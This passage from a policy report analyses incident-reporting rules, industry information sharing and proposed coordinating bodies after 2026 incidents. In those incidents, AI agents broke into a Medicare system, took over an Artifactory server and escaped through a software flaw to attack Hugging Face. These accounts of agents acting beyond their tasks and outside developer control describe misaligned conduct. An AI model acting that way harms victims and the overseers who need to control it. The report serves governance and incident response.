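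The complaint is still largely fair, because victims also need to find out whose agent it was. A page of advice for them could recommend saving the logs before rebuilding a server, sharing the intruder's server addresses and account names once it is safe, and asking the main AI developers whether they recognise any of them.

### The White House's demand

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Its leaders added that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). "Immediately" could mean the hour of the first alarm, the day a company recognises its own model, or the end of its investigation. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have claimed to be on time in the Medicare case, where it waited at least 29 days after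 recognising its own model because it wanted to finish investigating first.

The task force also has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). It can embarrass a company or ask another agency to use its powers, but it cannot fine anyone for reporting late. Its first formal meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the task force had commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three topics. Attendees did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

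Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026) reports that on 12 November Emil Michael, the Department of War official in charge of designing the reporting system, described progress on national reporting standards for developers. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), task force members discussed possible approaches but adopted no rule or new legal protection. So in early December a developer could report voluntarily to NIST, the NSA or CISA, but the government had not announced a finished process or a binding deadline.

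The government's earlier framework for advanced AI did not help either. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. The White House planned to keep the framework secret, and the companies that had seen it were essentially relying on memory, so an engineer responding to an incident at night would have no written procedure to follow.

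Geller (2026) points out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, which helped write the ten practices, has no visible role in the task force. Two separate federal reporting channels could therefore develop. From January, a developer whose agent causes a serious accident may have to report to three states and the EU, while the White House expects to be told immediately. The task force has called for clearer and less duplicative requirements. A single form that every authority accepted would save the developer hours that it could spend warning the victim.

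### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI observes that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, breached organisations and government testers. Mandatory reporting rules already existed in several places but did not make these events public. GovAI makes seven recommendations, and the 2026 cases show why each is needed.

| Recommendation | Related problem in 2026 |
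|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | no rule required OpenAI to tell an authority about the takeover of Artifactory |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | the agents in the main cases were all working inside the developers |
| Require independent investigations of serious events | the researchers invited by OpenAI had six days and a scope it had agreed |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face spent a week looking for the culprit |
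| Specify which data developers must preserve | the outside researchers saw no message-board entries from 26 June to 6 July |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Services Australia |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering the takeover |

Extending reporting laws to near misses and internal use would speed up responses the most, because it would have made the events of early July reportable. Independent investigations and rules on preserving data would mainly help people learn from an incident after it is over.

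Better attribution would address the longest delay in the Hugging Face case, but it is technically difficult. A developer could make its agents identify themselves whenever they contact another computer, but this works only while an agent uses its normal connection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from a computing environment they had taken over from another company's customer, so their traffic would probably have carried no such label. A shared store of developers' server addresses and account names, like the Conficker group's store of sinkhole data, might have worked better.

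### Reporting in nine other industries

AI regulators can learn from industries with longer experience of incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares US reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It sorts them by policy goal, who sends and receives reports, type of incident, how far the danger had developed, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

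Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both learning and punishment, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. They therefore suggest that a government with both goals may need separate systems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, technicians and others.

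When several groups report incidents, they can also fill gaps in one another's knowledge. An estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's database. Most of the reports come from one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of them and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported. This kind of overlap is even more necessary for AI incidents, as the search for Hugging Face's intruder showed. California lets the public report critical safety incidents, but their reports must meet the same high threshold, and a victim may not know that an AI model was involved.

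The comparison has limits. A pilot who hits a goose knows what happened and which aircraft was involved, and the FAA already regulates all the parties. No agency has similar authority over both AI developers and the many kinds of organisation their agents might reach. The study also compares designs without measuring how quickly reports led anyone to act.

### Criteria for international escalation

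A country that learns of an incident has to decide whether to alert others. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for officials to apply in order.

1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. No existing exclusion applies, such as one for military systems.
3. The incident involves help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights or loss of the developer's control. Any of these triggers escalation before harm occurs.
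4. The incident shares a root cause with other recent ones. If so, the official assesses them together.
5. Harm has occurred and is severe or catastrophic.
6. Containing it requires other countries' help.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. A near miss has revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

The result is one of three decisions: escalate, which calls for international coordination; alert, which calls for sharing information or offering support; or discard. Of ten documented incidents, the researchers escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part, and less well for harms that build up through many small interactions, such as damage to users' mental health. For those, the researchers suggest setting a normal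 level and escalating when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses.

The Hugging Face intrusion would probably pass the third test, because OpenAI had lost control of agents that were attacking another company. The Medicare break-in is harder to classify. One agent acted outside its task and then stopped, so an official might regard the break-in as a near miss and issue an alert. Either way, Canberra would have learned something before 10 September if OpenAI had informed an official when it recorded the break-in on 12 August.

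The test is modest evidence for the criteria. The same people wrote and applied them, using incidents chosen to cover different kinds of risk, so the test does not show how often officials would raise false alarms or whether two officials would agree. One of the ten incidents, from the loss-of-control category, involved an autonomous agent but produced only an alert, which suggests that "loss of developer control" needs a tighter definition. The criticism of existing laws is stronger because anyone can check it against the statutes.

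### Candour and liability

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the White House wants companies to report candidly and wants lawsuits, rather than new rules, to keep AI safe. These aims conflict because a candid report gives plaintiffs useful evidence. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects disputes over who pays.

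Supporters of liability can argue that victims deserve compensation and that a company that pays for accidents will take more care to prevent them. Fines are a weak substitute at their present level. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. If the chance of discovery were one in ten, a company that stayed silent would face an expected fine of at most $100,000 per violation, which is less than it might lose in business by admitting the incident.

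Those who favour protection reply that in control incidents the developer usually has the facts needed for a lawsuit. If reporting brings developers only trouble, outsiders may never learn enough to sue. US law may also offer victims less than it seems to. Fischer and Presta explain that the main federal computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and when an agent acts without instructions, it is hard to say who intended anything. Civil negligence claims remain possible, and uncertainty about them may make lawyers cautious.

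The task force has recommended a safe harbour for companies hit by AI-driven attacks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the proposal, under which federal agencies would give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. This might help a company in Hugging Face's position but would do little for a developer in OpenAI's, and it would not stop private lawsuits.

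The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may lapse at the same time. It shields companies from some liability when they exchange technical signs of an attack, such as the server names that linked the two companies' investigations in July. In September, Congress extended it only until 11 December 2026. If it lapses, companies' lawyers will have more reason to withhold these details, which speed up attribution.

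A safe harbour for developers would be easier to defend if it required them to tell the victim as well as the government. Companies would then be less able to gain protection through a confidential report that never reaches the people affected.

### Early partial or complete reports

Regulators are giving companies mixed signals about when to report incidents. The White House objects to delay, while the AI Office found OpenAI's report insufficient. A company that expects to be faulted for an incomplete report has a reason to wait until it finishes investigating, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. But if the AI Office accepted any report, a developer could meet its duty with one vague paragraph.

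The EU code avoids most of this conflict by splitting the report into stages. A developer files an initial report within days, updates it at least every four weeks, and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. Officials can then judge the first report on speed and the last on completeness. California's SB 53 requires a single report giving only the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use. A developer could easily prepare that in three days, so the law's 15-day deadline looks generous.

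If regulators punish honest errors in a first notice, companies will go back to waiting before they report. Regulators could instead penalise only missed deadlines and deliberate falsehoods, and require companies to correct the notice as the facts become clearer. A first notice should also name the affected system, which is not among the four things that SB 53 lists.

### New laws or existing standards

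Thallam (2026), in the Lawfare article *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the incidents on faulty testing environments and disputes the idea that clever models escaped from careful keepers. Thallam argues that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the faults. The record supports this well. A misunderstanding left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet, and OpenAI let agents with hacking skills write to a store they all shared. The ten federal practices also draw heavily on existing NIST standards, including long-established advice to give each user only the access it needs.

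Existing standards would not have prevented every failure. OpenAI's agents escaped on 8 July through a previously unreported software flaw. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI's on-call staff had seen agents scanning the network and decided to let the run continue. NIST, NSA and CISA accept that unpredictable agents with advanced hacking skills raise new problems for prevention, response and reporting.

The dispute matters less for reporting than for prevention. Better testing environments would mean fewer incidents, but they would not make a company tell Services Australia about the ones that still happen. Thallam suggests that Congress could plausibly create an incident-reporting regime. If the lapses were basic, the case for reporting may be stronger, since a regulator without reports cannot know which standards companies are ignoring.

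Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, one of several responses proposed in Congress. It would require companies to be able to shut down their models and cut off users' access, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could already stop its agents, and began to do so about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. The bill would therefore address one of the shorter delays in that case, although it could matter a great deal for a company that has no way to shut down its models.

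Senator Mark Warner proposed mandatory NSA testing of powerful models before their public release. This might not have prevented the July attack, which happened while OpenAI was testing models internally. Warner's other proposal, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, is more relevant because its stated purpose is to improve how the government tracks and processes AI security and safety incidents. How much it would speed up responses would depend on whether it covers incidents inside developers and whether the reports reach victims as well as officials.

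## Sharing among developers and proposals for a coordinating body

Reporting laws require companies to share information with governments. Frontier developers also warn one another privately, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, and policy researchers have proposed new bodies to connect developers with officials and other industries. Most of these bodies were still proposals in December 2026.

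### How the Frontier Model Forum shares information

The Frontier Model Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 28 March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another, after about a year of work by their lawyers and technical experts. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds of information that members can share: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats against models, such as attempts to steal or tamper with them; and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking, helping to make biological weapons or acting autonomously.

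Under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving safeguards. Incident response is on the list, but the Forum defines this use as improving response plans in advance. The agreement is therefore better suited to learning between emergencies than to warning members during one.

The Forum treats sharing, a continuing exchange in several directions, as separate from incident reporting and response. It takes no part in mandatory reporting, and it advises governments not to let participation in a sharing scheme trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. That concern is reasonable, but under this policy six companies could learn of a dangerous pattern in agents' behaviour without any public body hearing about it.

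The Forum also argues that voluntary channels are generally better than legally required reports for near misses and other early warning signs, while GovAI wants the law to require reports of near misses. The takeover of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which began in late June 2026 and was discovered by OpenAI on 5 July, was the kind of early sign the Forum had in mind, so it is a fair test of the voluntary approach.

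### Recorded use

Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's misuse reports. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information on security flaws. In May, the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. Neither document gives dates or totals.

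On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they were using the Frontier Model Forum to share methods for detecting distillation attacks, according to a blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Forum's director told a House subcommittee in June that distillation copies the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

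Developers have an obvious reason to cooperate against distillation, since each loses if a competitor copies its model and none has to admit a mistake. The April announcement is therefore weak evidence that they would tell one another as quickly about a break-in by their own agents.

Outsiders cannot see how many warnings Forum members send, who sends them, or how long recipients take to read and act on them. The contents have to stay private, but the Forum could publish yearly totals, as the Tech Coalition does for Lantern, which also handles confidential information. The Forum could also publish the typical number of hours each member takes to open a warning, which would directly measure receipt delay.

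### The Forum and the July 2026 intrusion

The published accounts of the response to the Hugging Face intrusion do not show the Forum playing any part. In describing its initial response, OpenAI names its outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research, Hugging Face and JFrog, but not the Forum. Anthropic began searching its own records only after OpenAI's public statement of 21 July. Either Anthropic had received no private warning through the Forum, or it had received one and not acted on it.

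The agreement was also a poor fit for the event. The Forum restricts sharing to its members, so it could not have warned Hugging Face, Modal or JFrog. Its threat category covers attacks on models, but in this event models carried out the attack. OpenAI could have used the category for dangerous capabilities, since its agents had shown they could hack a server and coordinate without instructions.

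If OpenAI had told the other members on 6 July how its agents had taken over Artifactory, Anthropic might have started its search 15 days sooner, at least 67 days after the first break-in it disclosed instead of at least 82. The notice would not have helped Hugging Face.

Hugging Face might have benefited more from a service that let victims send the Forum the server addresses and account names an intruder had used, so that the Forum could ask all six members whether they recognised them. Hugging Face found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server through its own investigation. If it had found the name by 13 July and sent it through such a service, the search for the culprit might have taken a day instead of a week. A private inquiry would also be less likely than a public notice to alert the attacker. If no member recognised the details, the victim could focus on open-weight models and developers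 outside the Forum.

### Legal limits on sharing

Antitrust law limits cooperation among competitors because exchanging information can lead them to fix prices or hold back products. Sending a rival the text of a jailbreak is unlikely to raise antitrust problems, and the US antitrust agencies took a similar view of cyber threat information in a 2014 policy statement. If developers agreed to delay their next models until all of them had fixed a shared weakness, the legal risk would be greater because the agreement would restrict competition.

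Privacy and trade secrets are mainly a concern when developers share transcripts. A transcript may include passwords and personal messages that the agent read on a victim's server, and sending it to other companies would spread them further. It may also reveal how the developer trains and tests its models. Server addresses and account names reveal much less, and victims often need them to identify an intruder.

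Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also wanted to know when information that companies volunteer to the government could become public.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The act allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators", the technical signs of an attack, with one another and with the government. It protects them from lawsuits over the sharing and exempts it from antitrust law. It also exempts information that companies give the government under the act from public-records requests. In return, a company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat.

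The server name and storage account that linked the two companies' investigations in July would probably count as indicators, but most of a transcript would not. The act also protects only the sharing of information and not the break-in itself, so a victim could still sue a developer over the damage its agent did. This does little to ease the fear that a candid account will help the other side in court. The act also leaves a gap around distillation, because its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. That may be one reason Meserole singled out distillation as needing guidance.

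Congress set the act to expire after ten years, in September 2025. It has lapsed twice since then, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). It was still in force in early December, and its latest extension ends on 11 December 2026.

Support for a longer renewal of the cyber information-sharing law is broad. Business groups want Congress to add a ten-year extension to the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Banks and utilities are among the industries asking for protection until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll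 Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

A lapse would remove the protection for anything companies shared afterwards, though it would not make sharing illegal. Even short lapses do harm, because a lawyer drafting a permanent agreement cannot rely on a law that may expire within weeks.

### Proposals for a coordinating body

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks better sharing of information about threats and incidents second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research helped produce the ranking. The sample was small, and some of the report's contributors work for Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, which could gain business from the recommendations. Still, the ranking suggests that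 people in the field did not think the existing channels were enough.

| | AI ISAC | Clearing house for dangerous capabilities | AI threat fusion center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends | member companies and government agencies | developers, outside researchers and other "finders" | intelligence agencies and AI companies |
| Who receives | members, mostly in critical industries | a government coordinator, which passes serious reports to agencies and companies that can respond | approved staff in government and companies |
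| Who can order action | nobody; members decide for themselves | agencies, under their existing powers | agencies, under their existing powers |
| How secrets stay protected | membership rules and the 2015 act | limited circulation before publication | security clearances and classification |
| Status in December 2026 | planned since July 2025; unclear whether it has opened | not in this form | proposed |

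The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI ISAC to share warnings about AI threats across critical industries, and gave the task to the Department of Homeland Security. More than a year later, responsibility for the field was still unsettled. In August, a report described in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) urged the government to make AI a critical sector with CISA as its lead agency. But CISA is not on the White House's AI task force, and experts who spoke to Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, thought its absence could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators.

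*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes the clearing house, adapting it from the way security researchers disclose software flaws. A finder would report that a model could, for example, help design a pathogen. The coordinator would check whether the report was noteworthy and pass it to agencies, developers or cloud companies, giving them as much time as possible to prepare before the public knew. Under the proposal, Congress would choose the coordinator and strengthen the reporting duties that developers had under a 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so Congress would now have to create the duties from scratch.

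In July 2026 the White House opened its own clearing house, which uses AI to find and repair software flaws, according to Law360's *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that it would bring together AI developers and providers of essential services. The White House announced it in the same week that Hugging Face was trying to identify its intruder, but a body that collects software flaws has no obvious way to trace a runaway agent.

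A fusion center is an office where several organisations combine their information. Hersman proposed one for AI after the dispute over the Mythos and Fable models in June, mainly because intelligence agencies have information about hostile governments and weapons programmes that developers cannot access. Hersman worries most about biology, which has no established channel of this kind between companies and the government. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2012 that intelligence from earlier fusion centers, set up after 2001 to fight terrorism, was often poor and rarely timely.

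Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is modeled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, but it is effective partly because the law requires most brokers to join and a federal agency supervises it. A voluntary body could make rules about warning victims, but a member that disliked a ruling could leave.

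### International arrangements

In September 2026, before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington, US officials announced plans for a US–China incident line on AI risk. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. That is good advice, because a line is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

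The line would also carry only what the two governments know. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the break-in for at least 29 days before any government did. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese hospital's servers, the company would first have to tell Washington, and Washington would have to decide whether to call Beijing. The company could probably reach the hospital sooner by writing to it directly. The line would matter more if Beijing mistook the intrusion for an American attack, because a prompt call could stop it from retaliating.

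National AI safety institutes already have technical staff who could talk to one another. Some of them test models, as AISI does in Britain, but the institutes generally advise governments and cannot give orders. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, proposes giving them formal powers to respond to a crisis, with triggers agreed in advance and democratic oversight.

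The paper argues that the United States and China will not agree to binding rules until a disaster makes inaction too damaging. It therefore recommends that governments draft treaties in separate parts now, including lists of unacceptable risks, and have them ready to sign. It also recommends back-channels between governments and networks of experts. From the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, it concludes that countries respond best when they can use existing institutions.

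Three cases cannot establish this, and in one of them, the pandemic, countries responded separately even though the World Health Organization already existed. A treaty signed after a disaster would also not shorten the response to that disaster. Back-channels and crisis powers could shorten it, because they would be in place on the first day.

### Which delays each design would shorten

| Design | Delay it would most likely shorten | What this would have required in 2026 |
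|---|---|---|
| The Forum's present agreement | detection, at other developers | OpenAI telling members about Artifactory in early July |
| The Forum with an inquiry service for victims | attribution | Hugging Face finding the server name early |
| AI ISAC | notification of other possible victims | a member reporting the attack |
| Clearing house for capabilities | attribution, and action by defenders who had time to prepare | OpenAI reporting what its research prototype could do |
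| Fusion center | attribution, when the attacker is a criminal or a foreign government | nothing, since the agents had no such sponsor |
| US–China incident line | notification and receipt between the two governments | an incident that affected both countries |
| Safety institutes with crisis powers | action | legal power to stop a test |

The clearing house's purpose is to collect reports about what models can do, but the table includes it because those reports might also help in responding to an incident. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the intrusion by 16 July. If an agency had already held a report that OpenAI was testing an unusually capable hacking model, someone there might have thought to ask OpenAI about the intrusion.

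A shared body helps most with attribution because this often requires comparing records from two organisations. None of these designs would reliably help the company running the agent detect an incident sooner. In the Philadelphia case, an outside body could not have known there was anything to look for.

### Objections to a new body

Another body could give responders one more notice to write. Meserole told the House subcommittee that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new institutions. He runs one of those channels, but his argument is reasonable because some developers will soon owe reports to three states and the EU. A new body would save time only if a notice to it also met the other reporting requirements, or if it took over finding and phoning the victims.

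A central body can also become a single point of failure. Suppose each office independently has an 80% chance of reading a notice within a day of receiving it. If a developer writes only to a coordinator, which then writes to the victim, the chance that both read their notices within a day of receiving them is 64%. If the developer writes to both at once, the chance that at least one reads the notice within a day is 96%. Developers should therefore warn the victim directly and send the coordinator a copy.

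Members may also shape a body to suit themselves. The Forum recommends that reporting deadlines leave time for thorough analysis, because early reports may be unreliable. That advice makes sense for a final report on causes but not for a first warning, as OpenAI's long wait in the Medicare case showed. A body that included victims or their representatives would be less likely to overlook this difference.

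Leaks are a serious danger for a clearing house, which would collect descriptions of how to get dangerous help from a model. O'Brien and colleagues propose that it pass on only noteworthy reports, which reduces the risk. Incident warnings are much less dangerous to leak, because a first notice to a victim need not reveal anything that would help an attacker elsewhere.
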